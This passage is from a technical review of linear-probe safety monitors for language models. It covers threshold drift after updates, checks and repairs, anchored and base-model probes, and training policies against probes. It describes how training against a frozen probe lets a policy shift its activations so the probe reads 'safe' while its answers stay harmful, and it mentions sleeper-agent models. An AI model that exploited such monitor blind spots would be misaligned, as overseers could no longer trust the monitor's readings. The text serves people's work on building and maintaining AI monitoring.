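A rise of half a standard deviation more than triples the false alarms, but AUROC stays the same because both averages move together. Increasing the false-positive rate from 1% to 15% would take a rise of about 1.3 standard deviations. In the bottom row, the probe loses half its detections while the false-positive rate doesn't change. This is closer to the failures Duan measured, and a developer who checked only for false alarms would miss it.

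Strict thresholds are more fragile. With a threshold set at 5% instead of 1%, the same rise of 0.5 would take the rate to 12.6%, which is 2.5 times the target instead of 3.4 times. Shire and Kim also found fewer failures at 5%, in six of the 18 comparisons instead of eleven. Most of the difference came from updates that had narrowly failed at 1%.

A linear probe can rank prompts almost as well after large changes inside the policy. Its score depends on only one direction in the activations, so changes at right angles to that direction don't affect it. Tsatsos took probes fitted to four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In the successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. If both classes have the same spread in every direction, a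 probe keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of their separation after a rotation of $\theta$. For 30 degrees that is 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.90 to about 0.87. The measured changes in AUROC were smaller, from −0.011 to +0.027 on the prompt set used for training.

But the probes flagged more prompts here as well. At their default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% of the same prompts on the distilled models.

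### The two-moment model

An update can also widen or narrow the spread of the scores. If the harmless scores in the example rise by 0.5 and their standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.2, the threshold flags 6.4% of them, instead of the 3.4% it would flag if the standard deviation stayed at 1.

Shire and Kim tested whether these two changes are enough to explain the new false-positive rate. Let $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ be the mean and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ their values afterwards. The two-moment model moves every old score $s$ to

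$$\tilde s = \mu_1 + (s - \mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0},$$

and then counts how many of the moved scores reach the old threshold.

Suppose scores on harmless prompts averaged −4 with a standard deviation of 2, and the update changed these to −3 and 2.4. A prompt that used to score −0.5 was 3.5 above the old average. Multiplying that distance by 2.4/2 gives 4.2, so the prompt's predicted new score is −3 + 4.2 = 1.2. A probe with a threshold of 1 would now flag it. The calculation keeps the shape of the old score distribution, so it doesn't assume that the scores are normally distributed.

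In the second phase, Shire and Kim recorded predictions for 63 comparisons at various layers before any results existed. The predicted change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of them. Many of these were easy to predict because the rate had hardly changed. In the 22 comparisons where the rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the model's prediction was within that factor of the actual change in 17. A version that allowed only a shift, with no change in spread, was within it in nine, so the change in spread matters.

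The model can explain an update's effect afterwards but can't predict it, because it needs the mean and spread of the scores on the new policy.

### Which stages of post-training move a probe most

Supervised fine-tuning of a base model seems to affect probes much more than later training stages do. In Shire and Kim's data, supervised fine-tuning of OLMo-2 multiplied the false-positive rate by 5.9, although the prompt format changed at the same step. The later stages of OLMo-2 and of Tulu 3, another open model, multiplied the rate by 0.78 to 1.06.

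*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) shows the same pattern in probes that detect whether a model represents a prompt as a test. The probe directions for the supervised, DPO and final reasoning versions of OLMo were almost identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998. The base model's direction had a similarity of only 0.72 to the others at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 at 32 billion.

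Shire and Kim also describe two anonymous conference submissions that followed frozen probes through post-training. *Fighting the drift* used OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B, and found that most of the gap between a frozen probe and a refitted one appeared after the supervised stage. *The base case* used OLMo-3 7B and Apertus-8B, with a threshold set for 5% false positives. The probes' ranking of inputs held up, but the false-positive rate drifted, though less when the starting model had already been post-trained.

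Together these results suggest that another round of preference training will often leave a probe's threshold roughly where it was. A new release under the same name can disrupt a probe more. Mistral's move from Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 produced the largest loss of detection in Shire and Kim's study, and the two releases also differ in how the model handles positions in the text and how far back it can attend. Developers who receive a finished model from another company may not know which kind of update they have.

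### Checking a probe after an update

Shire and Kim compared several checks on 156 results from the first phase, which cover many layers of each model. Some of the checks need only the harmless prompts that developers used to set the threshold.

The estimated-rate check treats the scores as normally distributed and calculates how much of the distribution lies above the threshold $T$ before and after the update:

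$$\frac{1 - \Phi\big((T - \mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{1 - \Phi\big((T - \mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)}.$$

It raises an alarm if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. For the scores in the last example, the ratio is 4.8% divided by 0.62%, or about 7.7. A direct count runs the stored prompts through the new policy and counts how many reach the threshold. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is a general test for a change in distribution, based on the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.

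| Check | Data needed | Failures detected | Sound thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, by Duan's criteria | Labelled harmful and harmless prompts | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated rate | Stored harmless prompts | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count | Stored harmless prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | Stored harmless prompts | 96.6% | 54.3% |

A failure here means a change in the false-positive rate, which AUROC is not designed to detect. The general test detects nearly every failure but also flags almost half of the sound thresholds, because it reacts to changes among scores far below the threshold. Comparing the old and new activations as a whole is no better. The two Llama base models in the earlier table scored at least 0.993 at every layer on a standard similarity scale, where identical representations score 1, yet the false-positive rate tripled.

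The direct count is error-prone because it relies on few flagged prompts. With 1,000 stored prompts and a target of 1%, about 10 should reach the threshold, but the actual number will often fall anywhere from 4 to 16 by chance. With 10,000 prompts, the expected count is 100 and the usual range is about 80 to 120. Harmless prompts are easy to collect, so developers can use the larger set and have little reason to estimate the rate from a normal curve.

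Checks on harmless prompts cannot show whether the probe has become worse at detecting harmful ones. To measure this, developers need labelled harmful prompts that they kept out of the probe's training. With 500 such prompts and a true detection rate of 75%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so a serious fall would be obvious.

### Resetting the threshold

If the probe still ranks prompts well, developers can keep it and choose a new threshold. They run the stored harmless prompts through the new policy and find the score that only 1% of them reach. In Shire and Kim's nine first-phase comparisons, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. For a small non-linear probe, it brought the rate to within a factor of two of the target.

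Resetting the threshold can lower detection. In the Mistral comparison at the top of the earlier table, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update. After the update, it caught 79.1% with the old threshold and 35.1% with a new one that returned the false-positive rate to 1%. The increase under the old threshold came entirely from flagging more harmful and harmless prompts alike. This hid a slight decline in how well the probe ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. In most of the other comparisons, detection after the reset was close to its original level or above it.

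The stored prompts have to resemble the traffic the monitor will process. Shire and Kim report that *The base case* found that using prompts from another population left the false-positive rate off target. Scores can differ between datasets even on one model. In Tsatsos, a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one dataset caught only 19% to 34% of those in another.

Some developers may prefer to set the new threshold using live traffic, which is current and needs no storage. If the old threshold flagged the 14 highest-scoring requests in every 1,000, they could choose a new one that flags the same proportion. This works only if the share of harmful requests stays constant. If that share rises from 1% to 5%, about 50 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, but the new threshold still flags only 14, so it misses most of the harmful ones. In Shire and Kim's simulation of that change,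 the probe caught only 21% to 23% of harmful prompts on the main dataset.

All of these checks and repairs assume that nobody has tampered with the update or with the stored prompts.

### Adjusting the probe's inputs

Before applying its weights, a probe usually standardises each activation by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation measured on its training prompts. Developers can remeasure both on the new policy and leave the rest of the probe unchanged. This corrects shifts and changes of scale in individual activations.

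Subtracting the updated model's average activation repairs the probe only if developers compute that average over prompts with the same mix of harmful and harmless as the original training set. Suppose an activation is −2 for harmless prompts and +2 for harmful ones, so it averages 0 over an even mix. If an update adds 1 to every value, the average over the same mix becomes 1, and subtracting it restores −2 and +2. The average over harmless prompts alone would be −1, and subtracting that would give those prompts a value of 0, which is 2 too high.

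Shire and Kim found that when the repair used the original balanced prompts, the false-positive rate returned to between 1.01 and 1.71 times its target. When it used traffic that was 99% harmless, the rate was 5 to 10 times the target on one dataset and more than 20 times on the other, usually worse than making no repair.

Realignment changes the inputs more thoroughly and can repair a ranking, which a new threshold can't, but it doesn't reliably restore the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim tried two ways to fit the map, on their 18 comparisons and on nine fine-tuning runs. Ridge regression, which penalises large entries in the map, left the rate more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in all 27 cases. A Procrustes map, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, missed by that much in 13. AUROC stayed high throughout, but the frozen probes already ranked prompts well in these cases,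 so there was little for realignment to repair.

One possible reason is that regression tends to pull predictions towards the average. If realignment narrowed the spread of harmless scores by 20% without changing their order, a threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts would flag about 0.2%. Shire and Kim's tests of this explanation gave mixed results. Whatever the cause, the solution is to choose a new threshold from the realigned scores of harmless prompts that were not used to fit the map.

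Duan's repairs all worked, but that may not hold for every model either. According to Shire and Kim, realignment in *Fighting the drift* recovered much of the lost accuracy, but it sometimes did worse than refitting the probe, and sometimes worse than leaving the probe frozen.

### When to refit instead

Refitting means training a new probe on the new policy's activations. Developers can reuse the old labelled prompts, as they could for the Gemini probes, unless the probe predicts the policy's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse. In that case the prompts need new labels, because the new policy may respond to them differently.

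| Repair | Data needed | Ranking | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Stored harmless prompts | Unchanged | Restored |
| New standardisation | Training prompts in their original mix | May change slightly | Close to target |
| Realignment | The same unlabelled prompts through both policies | Usually restored | Often off target |
| Refitting | Labelled prompts through the new policy | Usually restored | Needs a new threshold |

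Duan recommends trying realignment before retraining because realignment needs no labels. But a developer who kept the original labelled prompts already has labels, and running those prompts through the new policy takes about as much work as collecting activations to fit a realignment map. The map is also harder to fit than a probe. For a layer with 4,096 activations, a linear probe has 4,096 weights, while a full map has almost 17 million.

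Realignment is more useful when the labels are gone or too sensitive to keep, or when many probes read the same layer, because one map serves all of them. Developers have to plan for it by saving the old activations, or the old policy, before they switch. (Some probe designs reduce the need for any repair, by describing activations relative to fixed examples or by training on the base model.)

A probe does not need refitting when only its threshold has failed. In Shire and Kim's study, the AUROC of refitted and frozen probes differed by a median of 0.002 across 16 sets of layers, so refitting would have helped very little.

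After an update, developers can first run their stored harmless and harmful prompts through the new policy. If AUROC is about the same, a new threshold is probably enough. If it has fallen, they can refit the probe, or realign it if they have no labels, and then set the threshold on separate harmless prompts. They should do this for quantised and otherwise compressed versions too. Duan found a few large drops even in these versions, and Shire and Kim cite another anonymous submission in which pruning, which removes some of the weights, made a frozen probe flag fewer prompts.

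## Can parts be built in advance to fit later versions?

Developers can prepare for an update instead of repairing a probe afterwards. They can constrain the next model's training so that the old part still works on it, choose a probe that depends less on one model's activations, or design post-training to carry over to a new base model.

### Training the new model to suit an old classifier

Image search systems had this problem before language-model monitors did. A network called an encoder turns each picture into a vector, and the system finds matches by comparing vectors. Switching to a better encoder usually makes the stored vectors useless. Suppose the old encoder gives pictures of Ann the vector (1, 0) and pictures of Ben (0, 1), while the new one does the opposite. Each encoder separates the two people, but a new picture of Ann would match the stored vectors for Ben. The usual solution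 is to rerun the whole collection through the new encoder, which can mean billions of pictures.

Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, avoid this by making the new encoder work with the old classifier, the final layer that the old encoder used in training to name the person in each picture. Write $\theta$ for the new encoder's weights, $w_{\text{new}}$ for its own classifier and $w_{\text{old}}$ for the old one. Training lowers

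$$\mathcal{L}(w_{\text{new}}, \theta) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}(w_{\text{old}}, \theta),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual classification loss and $\lambda$ sets how much compatibility counts. The old classifier stays frozen, so the encoder can lower the second term only by producing vectors that the old classifier reads correctly. In the example, this would stop Ann and Ben from swapping places.

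The old face encoder was trained on half the people in a dataset, and the new ones were trained on all of them. The table gives the share of people that each system identified correctly at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Encoder for new pictures | Encoder for stored pictures | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 59.3% |
| New, trained independently | Old | 0.0% |
| New, penalised for distance from the old vectors | Old | 0.5% |
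| New, backward-compatible | Old | 67.2% |
| New, backward-compatible | The same new encoder | 73.9% |
| New, trained independently | The same new encoder | 76.9% |

The last two rows show that compatibility lowers the score by 3 percentage points, even after developers reprocess the collection. The drop was 1.6 points on a simpler test, deciding whether two sets of pictures show the same person. The third row shows that penalizing each new vector for its distance from the old one was not enough. Shen and colleagues suggest that this penalty was too restrictive. A classifier's loss lets the encoder move a vector as long as the picture stays on the right side of the classifier's boundaries.

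The method also worked with a deeper network and longer vectors. A third encoder, trained only for compatibility with the second, still worked with the first one's stored vectors. But the method failed when the new encoder used a very different classification loss, and when an added layer prevented its vectors from containing negative numbers. In both cases, the new encoder did worse on the old collection than the old encoder had.

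For a language model, the frozen probe would play the role of the old classifier. Developers would add the probe's errors on labelled prompts to the policy's training loss, so that the updated policy kept harmful and harmless prompts on the correct sides of the probe's old boundary. The image experiments don't show how much this would weaken the policy's other abilities. Training this way would also make the policy's weights depend on the probe, so developers could no longer change or discard the probe freely.

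### Saving information for a later conversion

Under backward compatibility, decisions made about the old model constrain every new one. Ramanujan, Vasu and colleagues (2021), in *Forward Compatible Training for Large-Scale Embedding Retrieval Systems*, leave the new encoder unconstrained and convert the stored vectors instead.

A conversion can't restore information that the old encoder discarded. If the old encoder learned only to distinguish red objects from blue ones, a blue circle and a blue square may have the same vector, and no map can separate them later. Ramanujan and colleagues therefore store a second vector for each picture, called side information, when they add it to the collection. It comes from another network, trained without labels to capture general features of images. Once the new encoder exists, they train a map $h$ to minimise

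$$\sum_x \lVert h\big(e_{\text{old}}(x), s(x)\big) - e_{\text{new}}(x) \rVert^2,$$

where $e_{\text{old}}(x)$ and $e_{\text{new}}(x)$ are the old and new vectors for picture $x$ and $s(x)$ is the side information.

"Forward Compatible Training for Large-Scale Embedding Retrieval Systems" reports retrieval accuracy higher than that of backward-compatible training by 18.1% on ImageNet (a large set of everyday images), 5.4% on pictures of places and 8.3% on faces. The new encoder loses no accuracy because it doesn't have to be trained to match the old one. However, developers have to store more data for every picture and convert all the stored vectors at each update, although converting a vector takes far less computation than processing the picture again.

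These experiments also used images. The closest equivalent for a monitor would be a store of labelled activations. With a map from old activations to new ones, developers could convert that store and fit a new probe for the new policy, even if they had deleted the harmful prompts for security reasons. They would still need some other prompts to run through both policies to fit the map. (Realignment uses a map in the other direction, from new activations to old.) Side information could be activations from several layers of the old policy, since one layer may have lost something that the new probe needs.

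If developers still have the prompts, refitting the probe is simpler, because its training set is usually a few thousand prompts rather than billions of images.

### Describing a prompt by its angles to fixed examples

An anchored probe is designed to work on different models from the start. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, by Bakker and Louizos at Qualcomm, describes each prompt by how far its activations lie from those of a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors. If $g(x)$ is a model's activation vector for prompt $x$ and $a_i$ is the $i$-th anchor, the probe's $i$-th input is the angle

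$$\arccos\left(\frac{g(x) \cdot g(a_i)}{\lVert g(x) \rVert\, \lVert g(a_i) \rVert}\right).$$

With 300 anchors, the probe always has 300 inputs, however large the model is.

Suppose a model has only two activations. It represents one anchor as (1, 0), another as (0, 1) and a new prompt as (0.87, 0.5), which is 30 degrees from the first anchor and 60 degrees from the second. Suppose another model represents everything the same way but rotated by 90 degrees. The anchors become (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the prompt becomes (−0.5, 0.87).

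| | First model | Rotated model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt's first activation | 0.87 | −0.5 |
| Angle to first anchor | 30° | 30° |
| Angle to second anchor | 60° | 60° |

The anchored probe gives the same score because its inputs are the same, whereas an ordinary probe that read the first activation would give a completely different score.

Multiplying every activation by the same number doesn't change the angles either, but adding to them does. If the first model added 1 to the first activation of every prompt, the angles would fall to 15 and 30 degrees. The method therefore works only to the extent that two models arrange prompts in similar directions. Bakker and Louizos set out to test whether they do.

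Their main version joins the activations from every layer into one long vector before measuring the angles, so nobody has to work out which layer of a 28-layer model corresponds to layer 20 of a 32-layer one. This method takes more computation than an ordinary probe, but little compared with the policy. For a policy with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, comparing one token with 600 anchors takes about 79 million multiplications, roughly 1% of what the policy does for that token.

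### How well anchored probes move between models

To move a probe, the researchers ran the unlabelled anchors through the new model and applied the old probe unchanged. They had several probes, each trained on a different model, and picked the one that did best on the other models for which they had labels. They used no labels from the new model.

The safety task was to predict, from the activations of the model's answer, whether Llama Guard 3 would label that answer unsafe. BeaverTails and Toxic-chat are public sets of prompts. The other tasks were to identify the correct answer to a multiple-choice question before the model had answered, and to predict from the first 128 tokens whether a solution to a mathematics problem would be correct. The table gives AUROC averaged over four models for mathematics and six for the other tasks.

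| Task | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe answers, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Correct choice, general knowledge | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct choice, TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Correct mathematics | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

Anchoring itself reduces performance only slightly, and it improves performance in mathematics. Moving the probe to another model doesn't reduce performance on general knowledge, but reduces it a fair amount on safety. Ordinary probes did no better than chance when moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and activations, so matching dimensions can't explain the transfer.

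A probe trained on a small model can also work on a much larger one. On general-knowledge questions, a probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.948 on one with 70 billion, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model. Developers could therefore train a probe with little compute before they have access to the large model. But probes transferred from the large model to the small one scored close to chance, and even the small model's own probe scored only 0.682.

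Results were worse on model families outside the original group. On Toxic-chat, the chosen probes scored 0.876 on OLMo-3-7B, 0.726 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.669 on GPT-OSS-20B. On BeaverTails, they scored 0.792, 0.630 and 0.575 respectively. The BeaverTails figures are very uncertain because these newer models gave unsafe answers to only 1.0% to 4.8% of the prompts, which would be between two and ten cases in a test set of 200. The same shortage of unsafe answers makes it hard to check any monitor on a well-behaved policy.

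Some probes failed to transfer because the new model held the same information but arranged it differently relative to the anchors. On mathematics, the transferred probe scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS, barely better than guessing, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS reached 0.787. Every probe from another model failed on Llama-3.2-3B's TruthfulQA answers, although that model's own probe worked well. Transfer tended to be worse for models that answered fewer questions correctly, so developers can treat low accuracy as a warning sign but not as a reliable test of whether a probe will transfer.

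Changing both the prompts and the model also hurt safety monitoring. A probe trained on BeaverTails and moved to another model scored only 0.651 on Toxic-chat. The Toxic-chat prompts, which come from real conversations, were further from the BeaverTails anchors than other BeaverTails prompts were. Choosing anchors that resemble the expected prompts may help.

The transferred safety probes lost more accuracy at a 10% false-positive rate than you would expect from their AUROC. Developers would also have to set a new threshold after transferring a probe.

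### Anchored probes after a policy update

Bakker and Louizos also repeated part of Duan's staleness test on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained probes to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones that sound alarming, then quantised the policy or fine-tuned it on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The table shows the range of changes in AUROC. The single-layer figures are averages over six probes, each reading a different layer, and the last column gives the results for one probe that reads all six layers.

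| Policy | Update | Ordinary, one layer | Anchored, one layer | Anchored, six layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Quantisation | −0.023 to −0.036 | −0.023 to −0.026 | −0.003 |
| 3B | Fine-tuning | −0.080 to −0.098 | −0.040 to −0.074 | −0.033 to −0.042 |
| 7B | Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.003 | −0.002 to −0.004 | −0.001 to +0.001 |
| 7B | Fine-tuning | −0.048 to −0.081 | −0.065 to −0.130 | −0.001 to −0.012 |

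The six-layer anchored probe did best by a wide margin, and its average loss never reached 0.05, Duan's criterion for a large drop. But anchoring probably contributed less to this result than the comparison suggests. On the 7-billion-parameter model, anchored probes that read one layer had larger losses than ordinary probes after every fine-tune. Much of the benefit may come from reading several layers, since a change confined to one layer then has less effect. The right comparison would be with an ordinary probe that reads the same six layers.

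The rotation argument doesn't explain the result either. In these tests, the updated policy processed the prompts, but the researchers kept the anchors' activations from the old policy. If an update rotated the policy's activations by 90 degrees, the prompt in the earlier example would be 120 degrees from the first old anchor and 30 degrees from the second, instead of 30 and 60. Running the anchors through the updated policy should fix this, but when the researchers tried it with the six-layer probe, it made little difference in some cases and made the results worse in others. For example, after the larger LoRA fine-tune of the 3-billion-parameter model, the loss was 0.065 with new anchor activations and 0.036 with the old ones.

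Developers who use anchored probes should therefore save both the anchor prompts and their original activations. They need the prompts to move the probe to a different model, and the saved activations may work better after a small update to the original model.

### Fitting the probe to the base model

A simpler way to prepare is to fit an ordinary probe to the base model before any post-training. Every later version built from that base starts with its weights, so a probe that relies on what the base model already represents might work on all of them.

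*The base case*, an anonymous submission that Shire and Kim describe, claims in its full title that safety probes trained on the base model best withstand post-training and fine-tuning. Its researchers trained probes on the base version and each post-trained version of two open models. They then applied every probe, without retraining it, to the other versions and to further fine-tunes of the final version. The submission was still under review when Shire and Kim cited it.

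Tsatsos reports results for probes trained on the base model, but not for probes trained at later stages and then applied to subsequent ones. This table shows AUROC on the prompt set used for training, with each test using prompt types held out from training.

| Base model | Base probe on the base | Base probe on the distilled model | New probe on the distilled model | Base probe on the chat model | New probe on the chat model |
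|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The base probes kept their accuracy, but a new probe always did better, by 0.006 to 0.033. New probes were more accurate on the successors than on their base models, and a base-trained probe captures only some of that improvement. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* gives a reason not to fit a probe too early in pretraining. A truth probe trained on a million labels had an error of 0.286 on OLMo-3 7B after 10,000 pretraining steps and 0.111 on the finished base model.

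A probe trained early can still work on much later versions of a model if its design suits the task. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes during OLMo-3's pretraining and tested them on later versions. The probes predicted benchmark performance, not safety. One design, trained at step 200,000, still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the final version, while another, based on LoRA, fell from 0.67 to 0.56. On Apertus-8B, a probe of the first design trained at step 400,000 scored 0.743 on the version from step 2,627,000.

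The case for base-trained probes is weaker when developers plan only small updates to a chat model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that probe directions in the post-trained versions of OLMo are nearly identical to one another but quite different from the base model's. That suggests fitting the probe after supervised fine-tuning if the next update will be another round of preference training. A base-trained probe makes more sense if developers expect to repeat all of post-training from the same base, because the next supervised model may differ from the current one. This distinction is an inference from separate studies, and *The base case* seems to favour the base model more generally.

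Developers should set the probe's threshold on the version they deploy, whichever version of the model they fit the probe on. Shire and Kim found that going from a base model to a chat model can greatly increase false alarms.

None of this helps when the base model changes. Tsatsos cites work at Anthropic on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. A direction that detected one sleeper agent also worked on others with different hidden goals, but only if they had the same base model.

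### Moving post-training to a new base model

A new base model also affects the policy, because its developers have to repeat the supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. One shortcut is to reuse the changes that post-training made to the old weights. If $\theta$ stands for a model's weights, the estimate for the new chat model is

$$\theta_{\text{new chat}} = \theta_{\text{new base}} + \big(\theta_{\text{old chat}} - \theta_{\text{old base}}\big).$$

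If post-training raised one weight from 2.0 to 2.5 and that weight is 2.2 in the new base model, adding the same 0.5 increase gives 2.7. The calculation requires no data or training, but both base models must have the same architecture.

*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) applied the weight difference from Llama 3.0 8B to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The new base model improved greatly and did better than Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 on some tests. The transfer worked best when the two base models were linearly connected, meaning that a model with weights anywhere on the straight line between theirs also performs well. This is likely when developers made the new base by training the old one further.

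The weight difference from fine-tuning an old base model is unlikely to work on a new base trained from scratch. Suppose that unit 1 in a layer of the old model responds to medical terms and unit 2 to legal ones, and that fine-tuning strengthened the output of unit 1. A new model may have learned the same two units in the opposite order, so adding the old difference would strengthen its response to legal terms. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) addresses this with re-basin, which searches for the reordering of units that best matches the two base models and applies it to the weight difference before adding it. To keep the parts of a transformer consistent with one another, the method matches whole attention heads first and then the units inside them. It can't help if the new model has no unit that corresponds to the old one.

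Many developers fine-tune by training small add-ons such as LoRA, and they can also prepare these for a later change of base model. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) found that further training of a base model mainly changes its feed-forward layers, which hold much of its factual knowledge, and has less effect on the patterns in its attention layers. The paper's method, Trans-PEFT, hides parts of the feed-forward layers at random while the add-on trains, so that the add-on depends less on them. Add-ons trained this way kept most of their performance on updated base models without further training. The method assumes that the new base model was made by training the old one further.

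Portable reward tuning avoids matching weights at all. As described in a 2025 paper of that name, it leaves the base model frozen and trains a separate network to produce a reward $r$, using the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the combined output

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)}.$$

Developers can later put a different base model into the formula and keep the reward, as long as both models use the same list of tokens. The system works like guided decoding and shares its drawback of running a second network for every token. On the paper's image and language tasks, it was about as accurate as older methods that must run two extra models, the old base and its fine-tuned version.

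A portable reward can overcorrect. Suppose the old base gives a polite answer 20% of the time and the training target is 40%. The learned reward multiplies the odds of a polite answer by 2.67. A new base that also starts at 20% will move to 40%, as intended. But if the new base is already polite 40% of the time, the same reward raises this to 64%. Adding a weight difference has a similar risk, because the difference reflects how much the old model needed to change.

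### Skills and safety behaviour

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from tests of skills, such as answering science questions or classifying images, which show little about whether a policy will still refuse harmful requests. A drop from 80% to 78% on a mathematics test is a small loss, but a drop from 99% to 97% in the share of harmful requests refused triples the number the policy answers. Attackers also look for requests the policy fails to refuse, so a high average refusal rate gives little protection.

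Refusals may depend more on the details of post-training than skills do. Tsatsos cites two studies in which fine-tuning mostly kept or strengthened computations that the base model already had, which would help a weight difference carry over to another base model. But he also cites Nguyen and colleagues (2026), who found that how a model computes a refusal depends on its post-training method, and that some methods produce a distinct mechanism. A weight difference that relies on such a mechanism may not work on a base model with a different internal structure.

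*Chat Vector* (2023) tested one kind of safety behaviour. It added the weight difference between Meta's Llama 2 chat model and the base model to a version of Llama 2 further trained on Traditional Chinese text. The resulting model followed instructions better and produced less toxic text. This is encouraging, especially because the behaviour carried over to another language, but the new model had been trained directly from the old base. Producing less toxic text on a fixed set of prompts is also easier than resisting a determined attacker.

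Anchored probes have more direct safety results, but these cover detection rather than refusals. Developers who transfer post-training to a new base model should therefore repeat their refusal and jailbreak tests on the combined model. They should also check how often it refuses harmless requests, since adding the old post-training changes to a base model that already refuses some requests could make it too cautious.

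## What if the policy was trained against the monitor being replaced?

The repairs described so far assume that the monitor only watches the policy. Developers can replace such a monitor at any time because it hasn't affected the policy's weights. But if they use the monitor's score as a training signal, so that the policy learns to lower it, the monitor acts as a kind of reward model. Removing the monitor later doesn't undo its effect on the policy, and a low score no longer means what it did before that training.

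Suppose a policy gives 100 harmful answers to 1,000 requests, and a monitor flags 90 of them. Developers then train the policy until the monitor flags nothing. If half of the 90 flagged answers become harmless and the other half stay harmful in ways the monitor misses, the policy still gives 55 harmful answers, including the 10 the monitor missed originally. Harmful answers fell by less than half, even though flags fell to zero. The title of *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) states the general point.

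Developers can use a monitor's score to train the policy in several ways. The most direct is to calculate how each of the policy's weights affects a probe's score and change the weights to lower that score. In reinforcement learning, developers can subtract the score from the reward, so the policy learns only which of its answers scored badly. They can also use the score to decide which of two answers is better, then train on those preferences with DPO. The near-zero readout experiments used the first two methods together for their probe, and the researchers warn that equal penalty weights don't put equal pressure on the policy across methods.

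### Frozen and updated probes compared

*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, an abstract from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compares three ways to handle the probe during such training. Developers can freeze it, keep updating it from its current weights, or fit a new one from scratch after every change to the policy. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests the same three options and gives detailed results.

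The researchers started with two models that answer harmful requests: Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1, which has no built-in moderation, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct after abliteration. Abliteration stops a model from refusing by removing a direction from its activations. They fitted the first probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from BeaverTails, then fine-tuned each policy for up to 50 steps. Each step had three parts.

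1. The policy answers eight harmful and eight harmless prompts.
2. The probe scores the activations at every token of those answers, and training changes the policy's weights to lower the scores. A KL penalty, measured on ordinary instructions, limits other changes.
3. Unless the probe is frozen, the researchers run the 1,500 labelled answers through the changed policy and refit the probe to the new activations.

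For a token with score $z$, where a positive score means harmful, the loss is

$$\max(0,\, 1 + z).$$

Suppose tokens in harmful answers score 2 and tokens in harmless ones score −2. If the probe is frozen, training can bring the loss to zero by shifting the policy's activations so that every score falls by 3, to −1 and −5. The answers can stay just as harmful. A refitted probe would put its boundary between the two groups again and return the scores to 2 and −2, so the shift would not lower the loss. Training would have to lower it another way, such as by making the policy write answers that resemble the harmless examples.

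Something close to this happened in the experiments. When the probe was frozen, its scores on harmful and harmless answers both fell, until the average harmful answer was on the safe side of the probe's boundary. Updated probes followed the activations as they changed, turning up to about 90 degrees from their original direction.

The table gives the harm score, from 0 to 1, that a language model assigned to each policy's answers to 40 harmful prompts, and the AUROC of a new linear probe that the researchers fitted after training. The polytope is a set of 16 non-linear probes that flags a token if any of them does.

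| Probe used in training | Harm, Mistral | Harm, Llama | New probe, Mistral | New probe, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Linear, frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Linear, updated | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Linear, new at each step | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Polytope, frozen | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Polytope, updated | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
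| Polytope, new at each step | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

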